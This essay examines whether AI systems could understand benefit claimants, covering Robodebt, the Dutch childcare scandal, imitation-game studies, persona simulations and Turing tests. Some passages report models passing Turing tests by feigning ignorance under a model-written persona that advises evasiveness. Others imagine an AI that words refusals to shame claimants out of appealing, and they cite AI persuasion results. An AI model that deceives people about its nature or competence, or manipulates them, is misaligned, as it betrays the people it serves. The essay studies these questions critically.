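Impartiality matters because two people who have done the same thing should get the same verdict, even if one of them is likeable. Sympathy for a defendant can also be unfair to his victims, who don't appear as vividly in the appeal papers. Consistency has a value of its own. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared the sentences that models and judges gave, using the judges' average as the benchmark because nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. A defendant who doesn't want his sentence to depend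 on which judge he gets has reason to welcome this. But a judge also scores worse on this measure if she departs from the average because she noticed something her colleagues missed.

Posner and Saran argue for the other reading. In a passage that Norton and Rapoport quote, they say that human judges can depart from rules when following them would have bad moral, social or policy consequences, and that this apparent weakness is a strength. That is certainly true in some cases, but the war-crimes appeal doesn't look like one of them, because the defendant's character swayed the judges, and nobody has shown that the precedent led to worse results for sympathetic defendants than for unsympathetic ones.

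Some facts about a person bear on the purpose of a law and others don't. The claimant's father was dying, which is relevant to good cause because the exception exists for people who couldn't reasonably have met the deadline. Her pleasant manner on the telephone is irrelevant. A good officer responds to the first fact and ignores the second. Spamann and Klöhn deliberately varied only an irrelevant fact, which an ideal official would have ignored, as GPT-4o did. Their materials therefore can't test whether a model overlooks relevant facts.

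The law often determines which facts are relevant. In experiments on sympathy, Wistrich, Rachlinski and Guthrie found that trial judges were more likely to cancel a credit-card debt if the debtor had run it up caring for a sick relative than on a spring-break trip. They note on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy that emotion can be directly relevant in other decisions. For example, judges must consider a defendant's background when they pass sentence. Similarly, a strict formalist in the benefits office would have to think about the deathbed, because the regulation on good cause requires it.

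So formalism is most worrying where the law gives no such instruction and its result is terrible. Cynthia Norton, a bankruptcy judge, told Rapoport that if the law and the evidence compel her to set a bad precedent, she will "hold my nose and do it". She first warns the lawyers that they might do better to settle, and when she rules she may add a footnote saying that she dislikes the result, or urge the higher court to reconsider. Her verdict in such a case could be the same as GPT-4o's, but an experiment that records only the verdict would miss the warnings and the footnote, which show her understanding of the people involved.

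Where the law leaves a choice open, different models may choose differently. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* analyzes 158,388 pieces of advice from five AI systems on whether someone should break a contract when a better offer comes along and the other party can get full compensation. In the baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, and Claude Opus 4.1 did so 3.9% of the time. The systems were advising a party rather than judging a case, but the results suggest that an office could settle a contested question of principle without noticing, just by choosing a supplier. Posner said in his lecture that when a case is close enough for a coin toss, he wants a human to toss the coin "so we can argue about it".

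### Robodebt

Governments have already automated parts of benefits administration with simpler programs than these, and some of the results were disastrous. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, was meant to recover payments from people who had supposedly under-reported their earnings. The system divided the tax office's figure for a person's yearly earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the two differed and the person didn't send evidence to explain why, the system could use the average to calculate a debt.

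Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and then claimed benefits for the other thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting that she had earned nothing. Her income for the year was A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. Judged by that average, she appeared to have concealed A$1,000 in each of the thirteen fortnights she was out of work. If the letter went to an old address, or she couldn't find payslips from years before, she would end up owing benefits she had been entitled to.

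When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, which the government had claimed from some 433,000 people.

Avoiding this took little insight into claimants. It was enough to know that casual workers' pay goes up and down, and officers had previously checked many such discrepancies by asking employers. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, found that people in government knew about the problem before the scheme started, so this was not just a case of one of Wiener's literal-minded machines doing what it had been told. Lawyers in the social services department advised in 2014 that the law did not allow debts based on averaging, but the proposal that went to cabinet said that no new legislation was necessary. From 2017 tribunal members ruled against debts of this kind. The government did not appeal, but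 it kept relying on averages alone until November 2019.

The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called the scheme "crude and cruel". She was struck by how little thought anyone had given to its effect on claimants, and by how far public servants were willing to go to please ministers who wanted savings. The first is a failure to understand people, or at least to try. The second looks like the more important cause, because the scheme continued for years after people had warned about it. Claimants had been describing their distress in public since early 2017, and the commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had taken their own lives. A program that understood all of those accounts would still have sent the letters, unless it also had some reason to object and somebody willing to listen.

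### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Computers had a smaller part in the Dutch affair. Over more than a decade the Dutch tax authority made tens of thousands of parents repay childcare benefit, often for whole years at a time, and treated many of them as fraudsters. From 2013 a computer model scored applications for risk, using the applicant's Dutch or non-Dutch nationality as one input. Officials then checked the high-scoring applications by hand, and officials also issued the demands for repayment.

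They applied a harsh rule. Parents had to pay part of their childcare costs themselves, and if a parent couldn't prove that she had paid her full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit. A gap of €300 in her receipts might cost her €10,000 (again, the figures are illustrative).

A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials about this in 2020. In its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), the committee blamed politicians for a law that left too little room for individual circumstances, the tax authority for how it carried out the law, and the administrative courts for upholding the all-or-nothing approach for years. The Council of State, the highest court for these cases, had reversed its position in October 2019 and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount instead. On that reading, the existing law had already allowed officials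 to take parents' circumstances into account.

Part of the harm did come from a failure to understand people. Officials classed many parents as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. That is a judgment about someone's state of mind, and officials often made it without looking into what the parent had known or meant. A missing signature may be a sign of fraud, but it may also be the fault of a careless childcare agency, or of a parent who reads Dutch badly and didn't know what the form required. A machine that was good at working out what people had been thinking might have prevented a good deal of misery, if officials had used it for that purpose.

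It's harder to say this of the people in charge. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, told the committee that in a 2017 memo she had advised her superiors that the authority had acted wrongly in one large group of cases and should compensate the parents, but they did not follow her advice. A second parliamentary inquiry published its report in 2024 as *Blind voor mens en recht*, "Blind to people and the law". "Blind" is a fair description of an official who never asked why a signature was missing, but it is generous to anyone who had read Palmen's memo, since the memo told them the authority had acted wrongly.

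### Knowing what people value and not being moved by it

A program might know exactly what the claimant valued and still give it no weight. It might know that she would rather lose the money than be thought dishonest, and that she renewed the car insurance because the car was how she got to the hospital. It might even use this knowledge against her, by wording the refusal so that she felt too ashamed to appeal.

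A philosophical tradition going back to David Hume explains how someone can know about something without caring about it. A belief is supposed to fit the world, so anyone who believes there is milk in the fridge should give up the belief if there is none. Someone who wants milk instead tries to change the world to fit the desire, by going to the shop. On the Humean theory of motivation, nothing can be both a belief and a desire, and people need both to act. If Hume's followers are right, an official who believes that the claimant dreads eviction has no motive to prevent it unless the official also wants something, such as to treat her fairly.

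In *Machines and Moral Judgment*, the philosopher Jacob Sparks points out that moral judgments fit this theory badly. People who judge that it would be wrong to refuse the form are trying to get something right, as they are with a belief, but the judgment also seems to move them, as a desire would. Some philosophers say that such judgments are beliefs, others say that they are desires, and some reject Hume's division. Sparks doesn't settle the dispute. He focuses on how moral judgment lets people step back from their inclinations, ask whether acting on them would be right, and let the answer change what they do.

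Sparks thinks a machine that merely predicted people's moral judgments would lack this ability, like the recruit who asks only what her supervisor would say. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward, doesn't obviously supply it either, because a program with a fixed reward has no way to evaluate whether it ought to pursue that reward. Sparks sees no reason to think a machine with this ability is impossible, but he says it is far from clear how to build one.

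Psychopathy is the usual example of knowing right from wrong without caring. It is a personality disorder whose signs include shallow emotions, manipulativeness and a lack of remorse. Studies have reached conflicting conclusions about whether psychopaths do know right from wrong. In *A Cognitive Developmental Approach to Morality* (1995), James Blair asked offenders about moral wrongs, such as hitting someone, and breaches of convention, such as talking in class. Even small children usually say that hitting would still be wrong if the teacher allowed it, but talking would not. The psychopaths in Blair's small sample distinguished much less between the two, and tended to call everything wrong regardless of what the teacher allowed. This suggests that they lacked some moral knowledge, though they may also have wanted to look reformed.

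Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?*, removed the temptation to call every act wrong. They told 109 prisoners that half the acts on a list were ones most people would call wrong even without a rule against them, and asked them to pick those out. Prisoners' overall psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010) went further in their title, *Psychopaths Know Right from Wrong but Don't Care*. They gave moral dilemmas to psychopathic offenders, other offenders and people with no criminal record, and the three groups made similar judgments. But "Don't Care" is an inference, because the dilemmas measured people's judgments, not their motivation. Together, these experiments make it plausible that somebody can know a good deal about right and wrong without being much moved by it, but they don't show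 that a psychopath's knowledge is complete.

A machine official might lack concern for people, as a psychopath does, without having a psychopath's motives for harming them. Psychopaths often do harm because they want money, status or excitement and other people are in the way, but a program that sorts late forms may want nothing at all. If its developers have trained it so that a claimant's reasons reliably affect its decisions, it does for her what a caring officer would do, and she might reasonably not mind whether it has anything like concern. An official's indifference is dangerous when it affects what the official does, and for a machine that depends on which considerations affect its decisions.

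But the developers' training covers only the situations they thought of, and the department can change the instructions. An officer who cares about claimants has a reason to object when she is told to start averaging their incomes. She may not act on it, because most people in that position want to keep their jobs, but some do, as Palmen did. An obedient program would not object. Developers could build one that did, but that is worrying too, because an official that overrides the law whenever it disapproves is a threat to the people who voted for the law. Norton's practice might be the better model. A program could apply the rule, state that the result is harsh and why, and send the case to someone with the power to change it. That would make some use of the program's understanding if someone read its explanation.

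### Persuasion

Skill with people can serve almost any purpose, and language models are now very good at one form of it, persuasion. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The paper is a preprint, so it may not have been peer reviewed yet. The donations make it more convincing than most research on persuasion, because people give up nothing when they only say they have changed their minds.

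To persuade someone, it helps to know what they already think, what worries them and what they would accept as a reason. This is also much of what an officer needs to know about a claimant. Having this knowledge doesn't make anyone more likely to use it well. A charity can use it to raise money for malaria nets, but a fraudster can use it to empty a pensioner's account, and a benefits department can use it to discourage appeals.

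Persuasion may take less understanding than this suggests. In earlier experiments with nearly 77,000 people, reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg and colleagues found that tailoring a message to the individual added little, and that models persuaded people mostly by packing their answers with factual claims. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. So the newer result is firm evidence that models can influence people, but only indirect evidence that they understand them.

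Volokh's blind test relies on a panel of retired judges to resist skilled advocacy, but no judge has spent a career resisting a machine that can beat debating champions. If the department trained such a machine to save money, the panel might agree with one refusal after another.

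## Whether a perspective can be understood without being lived

No program has lived a human life, which Weizenbaum thought an official needed, but human officials also judge lives unlike their own. If the 23-year-old officer with two healthy parents can come to understand the claimant with the unopened post, a machine's lack of a human life doesn't by itself rule out understanding. That lack might still be a serious handicap if people can understand unfamiliar lives only because of everything else they have in common.

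### Pretending to see colours

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans use the term *interactional expertise* for command of a group's way of talking and judging, gained through conversation without doing what the group does or living as it lives. A sports coach who never played the sport may have it. Collins and Evans contrast it with *contributory expertise*, the ability to do the activity itself.

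*Expertise Revisited I* (Collins and Evans, 2015) bases the idea on a difference between groups and individuals. A group's language grows out of what its members do, so there would be no tennis talk if nobody played tennis. But one person can learn to talk about tennis as players do, and to understand the game, without holding a racket. Wittgenstein said that if a lion could speak, we would not understand it. Collins accepts that talking lions would not have chairs in their language as people do, since their knees don't bend the right way. But he thinks a lion cub with a gift for conversation could learn to talk about chairs perfectly well if it grew up among people.

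The boldest version of the claim, the *strong interactional hypothesis*, holds that someone who has only talked with practitioners can in principle become so fluent that no test using language alone could distinguish them from a practitioner. Collins and Evans offer this as a conjecture for others to attack, and admit they didn't really believe it when they began testing it on blind people.

Collins and Evans's test is Turing's game with human players. A judge from some group puts written questions to two hidden people, one who belongs to the group and one who is pretending to. In the colour-blindness games, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally, and judges with normal colour vision questioned them. In the reverse game, people with normal colour vision pretended to be colour-blind, and the judges were colour-blind. Collins and Evans expected the colour-blind pretenders to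 do better, because they have spent their lives among people who talk about ripe tomatoes and red lights, whereas most people have hardly ever discussed colour-blindness with someone who has it.

They also ran games on perfect pitch, the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison. Perfect pitch is rare, so most people have had little chance to learn how those who have it talk about it, and should be easy to catch if they pretend to have it. *Experiments with interactional expertise* reports that both predictions held up. Judges couldn't distinguish pretenders who were well socialised in a group's language from real members, but could identify those who weren't.

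Blind and sighted players produced the same pattern, with blind people better at passing as sighted than sighted people were at passing as blind. The players communicated by text message, and judges typically asked six to eight questions of their own (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021, *The Modified Imitation Game*). Collins and Evans had chosen blindness as a hard case in which they hoped to find the limit of their hypothesis, and they were surprised not to find it. They have since said that the hypothesis needs modifying, because some conditions present from birth affect how the brain develops.

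Arsal and colleagues noticed some weaknesses in the design. Some judges ask harder questions than others, and some people had played several roles, although the analysis treated every game as independent. In their own version, eight blind and eight sighted people described what went through their minds when crossing a street, once as themselves and once pretending to belong to the other group. Different people then read the transcripts one at a time and judged whether each was genuine. The measure of their success was

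d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of genuine reports that a judge calls genuine, F is the share of faked reports that the judge calls genuine, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A judge who accepts 80% of the genuine reports and 30% of the fakes scores about 1.4. One who accepts 80% of both scores zero, so the measure doesn't reward gullibility. The results again suggested that people can pick up a group's unspoken knowledge by spending time with it, though sixteen speakers are not many.

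These games count against the strict version of Weizenbaum's claim, that an official must have lived through the very thing she is judging. They are weaker evidence about machines, because a man blind from birth has still been a child, crossed roads and worried about being run over. The games show that talking can make up for some missing experience, but not how much it could make up for on its own.

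The direction of the result counts against human officials. Blind people understand the sighted because they have to live in a world that sighted people arranged. Claimants similarly have to learn how officials think, while officials can do their jobs without learning much about claimants. Many officials would probably fail a test of how well they understand claimants if claimants asked the questions.

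### A sociologist among physicists

Collins was also a player. Since 1972 he had followed the physicists who search for gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time, and from the mid-1990s he went to nearly all their conferences. He couldn't do their calculations or help build their instruments, but he could argue with them over lunch.

Collins (2016), in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics*, describes two tests of what he had learned. In the first, a gravitational-wave physicist sent seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. Nine more physicists read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which, and two picked Collins as the real physicist. One way to score this is to subtract the wrong identifications from the right ones and divide by the number of judges:

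(0 − 2) / 9 = −0.22.

A score of 1 would mean every judge had spotted him, and guessing would give about zero. The organisers made the test easier for him by banning mathematical questions and removing signs of personal style. This was reasonable for a test of understanding gained through talk, but it means he passed as someone who can discuss physics, which is only part of being a physicist.

By 2015 Collins had been attending only about one meeting a year, and he took a harder test to see how much he had forgotten. It had eight new questions, which were also answered by three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the physicists' department, and two social scientists who knew his work. Several groups then marked the anonymous answers. The maximum score was 32.

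| Who answered | Marked by gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by social scientists who knew his work | Marked by other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists who knew his work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists rated Collins close to their own colleagues and well above other scientists who worked nearby. He had learned more about the subject from years of conversation than those scientists had from a physics education and the occasional seminar.

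The third column of marks matters more for machine officials. Social scientists who knew nothing about the field gave everyone nearly the same score, so they couldn't tell who understood it. Retired officers may judge well whether an opinion follows the regulations but still be poor judges of whether its writer understands life on benefits.

Collins also discovered that his knowledge was out of date. He was sure the physicists had wrongly answered a question about why a detector might need to be underground. He thought the main problem was changes in the density of the air above it. That had been the accepted view about ten years earlier, but the physicists had since decided that ripples in the ground mattered more. An officer who lived on benefits in her twenties may be similarly out of date if claimants now do everything through an app.

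### Why Collins doesn't extend this to machines

A language model might seem a perfect interactional expert, since it has no body and has learned everything from language. Collins agrees that an individual needs very little body to learn a language. In the 1990s he sided on this point with the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, who cited Madeleine, a woman described by the neurologist Oliver Sacks. She had been severely disabled from birth but spoke fluently about a world she had hardly been able to handle. But Collins held that computers could not be intelligent, because nobody could socialise them.

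His current reasons concern what models learn from. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) starts with a paper that Collins sent to some gravitational-wave physicists, which attacked the standard way of building detectors. The paper looked professional and its author was a physics professor, but the physicists decided not to pursue it. They had never heard of him or the journal, the paper struck them as typical of cranks who reject relativity, and something about the style seemed off. Physicists learn to make such judgments mainly by talking to one another in small groups, and language models have no access to those conversations. In 1996 the field ignored a paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, whose credibility had collapsed, and Collins found that no one else had read it. Yet in 2015 the main physics preprint server's screening software accepted it.

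Collins, Grote and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models eroding science understanding*, also asked a panel of models to write up the discovery of a black hole of 1,000 solar masses spiralling together with a neutron star of 10. No neutron star can be heavier than about 2.5 solar masses, but at most one or two models noticed this. None noticed that the signal from such a heavy pair would be too low in frequency for the detector. The request may have made the models less likely to notice, because it told them to write up a finding and didn't ask whether the finding made sense. It would be useful to know how astronomers would have done with the same request.

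Collins and Thorne think that models improve because of what people do. In 2023 ChatGPT failed a simplified version of the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about a game-show prize behind one of three doors. About a year later models were solving it, and Collins and Thorne suggest that people had written more about it or that developers had corrected the models by hand. They then invented a new version, on which models and people gave very different answers, and predicted that models would soon catch up in the same way. Their explanation is hard to refute because it fits both failure and success. The best evidence against it would be success on a problem that nobody had written about and on which developers had not corrected the models by hand.

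They leave open the possibility that machines could do better. They expect models to learn from speech, and can imagine placing one among the physicists to pick up the field as Collins did. Like Collins, it would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, and they think it would need a structured upbringing that resembled a human one. They also worry about who would control what it heard. Their objection is therefore mostly about access, and engineers might overcome it.

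Philosophers also use "tacit knowledge" in a different sense. According to *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026), Budding argues that language models can have tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it, which concerns the structure inside a system. Davies himself denied that neural networks had it. Even if Budding is right, Collins could also be right that models don't belong to the groups whose judgments they imitate.

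Collins's argument applies better to the latest physics than to a claimant's missed deadline. Few people know how gravitational-wave physicists talk over coffee, but bereaved people have written memoirs, poems and many forum posts. Much of what claimants know may be less well recorded, such as which letters they can safely ignore and what they are ashamed to put on a form. People who write about being poor may also not be typical of poor people. A model might therefore understand the claimant's grief better than her dealings with the benefits office.

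Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), who edited *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume on theory of mind in AI, raise a broader doubt. They point out that human social reasoning developed under pressures such as the risk of ostracism, physical harm and death, and they think it is unclear whether a machine could have the benefits of such reasoning without anything like those pressures. The imitation games can't settle this, because every player had faced such pressures.

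### Explaining an opponent's view

People can also misunderstand someone whose daily life is much like their own, because they disagree. In 2011 the American economist Bryan Caplan proposed an *ideological Turing test*. For example, a socialist answers questions while pretending to be a libertarian, and libertarians try to tell her answers from those of real libertarians. If they can't, she understands their position well enough to state it as they would. Caplan was responding to the economist Paul Krugman, who had claimed that liberals could explain what conservatives believed but conservatives couldn't explain what liberals believed.

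The psychologists Charlotte Brand, Daniel Brady and Tom Stafford turned the idea into an experiment in *The Ideological Turing Test*. They recruited 1,200 people in Britain, 200 from each side of the arguments over Brexit, Covid vaccines and veganism. Participants gave reasons for their own position and for the opposite one, and their opponents rated the reasons without being told who wrote them. A reason passed if opponents agreed with it at least as much as with reasons from their own side. Many reasons passed on each topic, and people whose reasons passed were less likely to call their opponents ignorant, immoral or irrational.

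A meat-eater can evidently give a vegan's reasons without becoming a vegan. An officer sometimes needs the same ability, to grasp why a claimant thought it reasonable to do something she would never have done. But giving someone's reasons is an easier test when those reasons are already well known. Anyone who followed the Brexit campaign could repeat "take back control" without knowing what it meant to the people who voted for Brexit, and so could a language model that was trained on such slogans. An officer would have to work out why a particular woman left her post unopened, because those reasons haven't been publicised.

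### Imagining and asking

Officials who say that shared humanity helps them often mean that they can put themselves in the claimant's place. *Perspective Mistaking* (2018), by Tal Eyal, Mary Steffel and Nicholas Epley, reports 25 experiments on whether doing this helps people judge others more accurately. Participants tried to read emotions from faces, spot lies and fake smiles, and predict their spouses' preferences, among other tasks. The experimenters told some of them to adopt the other person's perspective and gave the others no such instruction.

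Most people who heard about the tasks beforehand expected the instruction to imagine the other person's perspective to help. It didn't do so consistently, and if it had any overall effect, it made people slightly less accurate, while occasionally making them more confident. It made them less likely to assume that others felt as they did, but their new assumptions were no more accurate. In the final experiment, participants predicted more accurately when they could first talk to the other person about the matters in question, but not when they imagined the person's perspective.

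So an officer who pictures the deathbed may become more confident without becoming better informed. She would learn more by calling the claimant and asking what that month was like. The young officer with two healthy parents can do this as well as anyone, and so can a program that conducts interviews. The program may have an advantage, because it can give every claimant an hour and an officer with sixty files can't.

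The experiments don't show that shared humanity is useless, because they compared people told to imagine another's perspective with people who weren't, and both groups were human. Someone who recognises a fake smile without trying may be relying on a lifetime of smiling. The experiments also gave people little reason to mislead the person asking. A claimant has rent money at stake, so her answers need checking, and a good listener may need some idea beforehand of what a truthful answer would sound like.

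### Simulating particular people

In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on social issues. For each person, they gave GPT-4o the transcript and told it to answer new questions as that person would. They then compared its answers with the person's own, mostly on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour.

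The headline result was an accuracy of 0.85, which is easy to misread. People don't always agree with themselves, so the participants answered the survey again two weeks later, and they repeated about 81% of their answers. The model matched about 69% of their original answers. The researchers divided the model's accuracy by the person's own consistency:

0.69 / 0.81 = 0.85.

The model therefore got roughly three answers in ten wrong. The 0.85 is its accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. The adjustment is fair, since nobody can reliably predict an answer that the person would change in that time. But it can make a weak prediction look strong. If someone repeats only 60% of her answers and the model matches 54%, it scores 0.9.

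A model given only facts such as a person's age, sex, race and politics scored 0.71, so much of the success came from these basic facts, and the two-hour interview added the rest. The interview-based models were also better at predicting people's survey answers than their behavior in economic games, in which they divided money or decided whether to trust a stranger.

Relying on the sort of person someone is can mislead, as Angelina Wang, Jamie Morgenstern and John Dickerson (2025) found in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. They asked four models to answer questions as members of groups defined by traits such as race, gender, age or disability, and compared the answers with those of 3,200 people. They also had answers from people imitating a group they didn't belong to. For some groups, the models' answers were closer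 to these imitations than to what members said about themselves. The models' answers also varied less than members' did. Training helps to explain both results, because much of the text about a group comes from people outside it, and a program that learns to produce likely text will tend towards the typical answer.

A model's account of how "a blind claimant" feels about official letters might thus give the officer what sighted people imagine. Blind judges in the imitation games found that kind of imitation the easiest to detect.

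More information about each person helps, but not always by much. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins* (2025), Tianyi Peng, Olivier Toubia and colleagues built simulations of individuals from their answers to hundreds of earlier questions and tested them in 19 new studies. The correlation between the simulations' answers and the real people's averaged only about 0.2, where 1 would be perfect agreement in how people differed. The simulations worked better for people with more education and higher incomes, so they would probably be less accurate for many of the people a benefits office serves.

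These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) still recommends using simulated people to suggest hypotheses and explore populations, but not to replace studies of real people. It also cites a finding that GPT-4, playing assigned personality types, surpassed real human data on several psychometric indicators, the statistics psychologists use to assess questionnaires. This may be another sign of flattening, since a model playing an introvert may answer more consistently than a real introvert, who sometimes loves parties.

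### Predicting an answer and knowing the reason

Suppose a simulation of the claimant correctly predicts that she won't open a brown envelope from the benefits office. It might have inferred that she is frightened of what the letter says, or it might have learned that people who have returned two forms late usually return a third one late. Fear may help to excuse her, but a record of late forms doesn't, so an officer who received only the prediction wouldn't know whether to forgive her.

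The two explanations lead to different predictions about what would get her to return the form. If she is frightened, a friendly phone call might get it back within a day. If she doesn't think the letters matter, the call will probably achieve nothing, but a warning about her rent might work. A system that had grasped her reason should predict her responses correctly, even in situations unlike anything in her records. Matching her answers to a fixed survey is much weaker evidence of understanding, because a system can often do that by knowing what similar people say.

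Good prediction isn't necessary for understanding either. The claimant's sister may know exactly why brown envelopes frighten the claimant and still be unable to predict which ones she will open. The simulation might predict the claimant's answers to a survey of two hundred questions better than her sister could, with most of the questions about matters the two never discuss, but be much worse at explaining the one thing the officer needs to know.

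Some philosophers think that even a correct explanation could leave something out. Chen and colleagues give the example of someone who knows that the Sun is 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth, and then sees a bowling ball next to a peppercorn. The person learns no new figure but seems to understand the difference in size better, or in another way. An officer who has sat at a deathbed may have a similar kind of understanding that a colleague who has only read about deathbeds lacks. If it helps the officer ask better questions or notice when something in an answer seems wrong, a test could detect the difference. If it never affects what the officer asks or decides, it is hard to see what a claimant loses when her officer lacks it, unless she also wants the person judging her to know how the experience felt.

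## What tests of social understanding have measured

To measure how well machines understand people, researchers have mainly tested whether a machine can pass for human in conversation, whether people prefer its moral judgments when they don't know who made them, and whether it can work out what a character in a short story believes. Language models now do well on many of these tests, but none of the tests is much like the daily work of a benefits office.

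### Passing for human

For about seventy-five years, no program convincingly won Turing's game. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 paid online participants. An interrogator exchanged text messages with two witnesses at once, a person and a program, each trying to come across as the human. After five minutes, the interrogator judged which one was human and explained why. Each participant played eight rounds, half as interrogator and half as witness, which produced 1,023 usable games with a median length of eight messages.

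The programs were GPT-4.5, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, GPT-4o and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s. Jones and Bergen included ELIZA to check that interrogators could spot a weak opponent. They told each language model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human. In some games they also gave GPT-4.5 and Llama the persona of a young introvert who knows internet culture and uses slang.

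| Program | Chosen as the human, with persona | Chosen as the human, without persona |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 73% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56% | 38% |
| ELIZA | not tried | 23% |
| GPT-4o | not tried | 21% |

Interrogators who guessed at random would pick the program as the human half the time. When GPT-4.5 used a persona, interrogators picked it considerably more often than they picked the real person. Without the persona, its score was half as high and not significantly better than that of ELIZA, a program that follows simple rules.

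With the persona, Llama won 65% of its games against online participants but only 45% against the students. UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* suggests that the students may have done better because they could ask each other about campus life.

Five minutes is a short time, so Jones and Bergen repeated the experiment with fifteen-minute games, which had nearly three times as many messages. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so they used GPT-5 instead. Across all the experiments, three systems, including GPT-5, won at least half their games when given suitable prompts.

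These games were all in English, with American participants in the main experiments. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected a model to do worse in Finnish, because there is less Finnish text to learn from and everyday speech differs a good deal from the written language. In May 2026, 36 Finns each questioned ChatGPT 5.2 and another person. In their final verdicts 17 were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Scored as in Collins's games, this gives

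(17 − 16) / 36 = 0.03,

or almost exactly chance.

Segersven and Henttonen had said in advance that the model would pass if the judges' score did not differ significantly from chance. The model passed, but with only 36 judges, the 95% interval runs from about −0.30 to 0.36. Like the benefits office's comparison of twenty pairs of opinions, the experiment was too small to rule out a sizeable difference.

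The judges' reasons are more informative than the score. Sixteen judges took colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human writer, in 23 assessments altogether, and were right in two. When people imitate other people in such games, style has usually been the best clue, because outsiders get the local way of talking slightly wrong. ChatGPT got it right, so judging by style made the judges worse at detecting a machine. They did better when they relied on memories, tastes and feelings, or on what they knew about the quirks of language models.

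American interrogators also cited linguistic style more often than any other reason. In *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), statistical models successfully used differences in the linguistic features of two texts to predict which one an interrogator would take for human.

### Why the game rewards hiding competence

Some of the most accurate verdicts in Jones and Bergen's games came from interrogators who noticed that a witness didn't know something "any AI should know". To win, a language model therefore has to show less knowledge than it has. According to UC San Diego, Bergen said the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and he thinks the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. Turing foresaw part of this when he wrote that a machine playing the game would deliberately get some of its arithmetic wrong, since its speed and accuracy would otherwise give it away.

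The Finnish experiment shows the incentive especially clearly because Segersven and Henttonen had the model write the persona. They described the experiment and asked for instructions that would make a language model a credible imitator. In the model's instructions, the imitator's aim is not to seem intelligent or helpful. It may forget details, answer evasively and change its mind a little. It should avoid lists, balanced arguments and "understanding everything too quickly and perfectly".

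An officer who followed these instructions would be terrible at the job. If a claimant asked when her thirty days began, the reply "no idea, sometime in March maybe?" would sound human but wouldn't help her. An excellent official program would give her the date and the regulation, and might fail the test within a minute for doing so.

Still, feigning ignorance convincingly takes some knowledge of people. The imitator has to judge what an ordinary Finn wouldn't know and roughly how she would dodge the question. Bergen suspected that models can appear human but may be less able to work out what appearing human requires. The Finnish result is some evidence against his view, since ChatGPT devised a workable plan from a short description. However, it may have learned what works from articles about earlier Turing tests.

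Passing a Turing test mostly shows that a program can sound the way a particular group of judges expects a person to sound. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of Jones and Bergen's games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Hardly any of this questioning requires a program to explain why somebody did something odd, as the officer must in the case of the unopened post.

More demanding judges might be better at telling a model from a person. In Jones and Bergen's games, asking about human experiences was one of the least effective strategies, which they attributed to the huge amount written about experiences such as being in love. But Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier Turing test among rock climbers in which a model knew the slang and the facts but couldn't talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Climbers probably have a more exact idea of what fear on a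 rock face is like than most people have of what love is like. Bereaved judges might likewise detect a model by asking about deathbeds, or the model might have read enough to convince them.

### Moral judgments without names attached

*Prolegomena to Any Future Artificial Moral Agent* (2000), by Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser, describes a *moral Turing test*, in which the interrogator may talk only about morality and the machine passes if the interrogator can't tell it from a person. A machine could fail this test by behaving better than people do. If it never makes excuses for itself, for example, the interrogator may guess that it's the machine.

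So Allen and his co-authors proposed a comparative version. A judge reads descriptions of what a person and a machine did, with identifying details removed, and says which behaved less morally. The machine passes if judges don't pick it more often than they pick the person. They saw drawbacks in this version too. A machine could do some dreadful things and still pass on average, and people may reasonably want a machine to behave better than they do.

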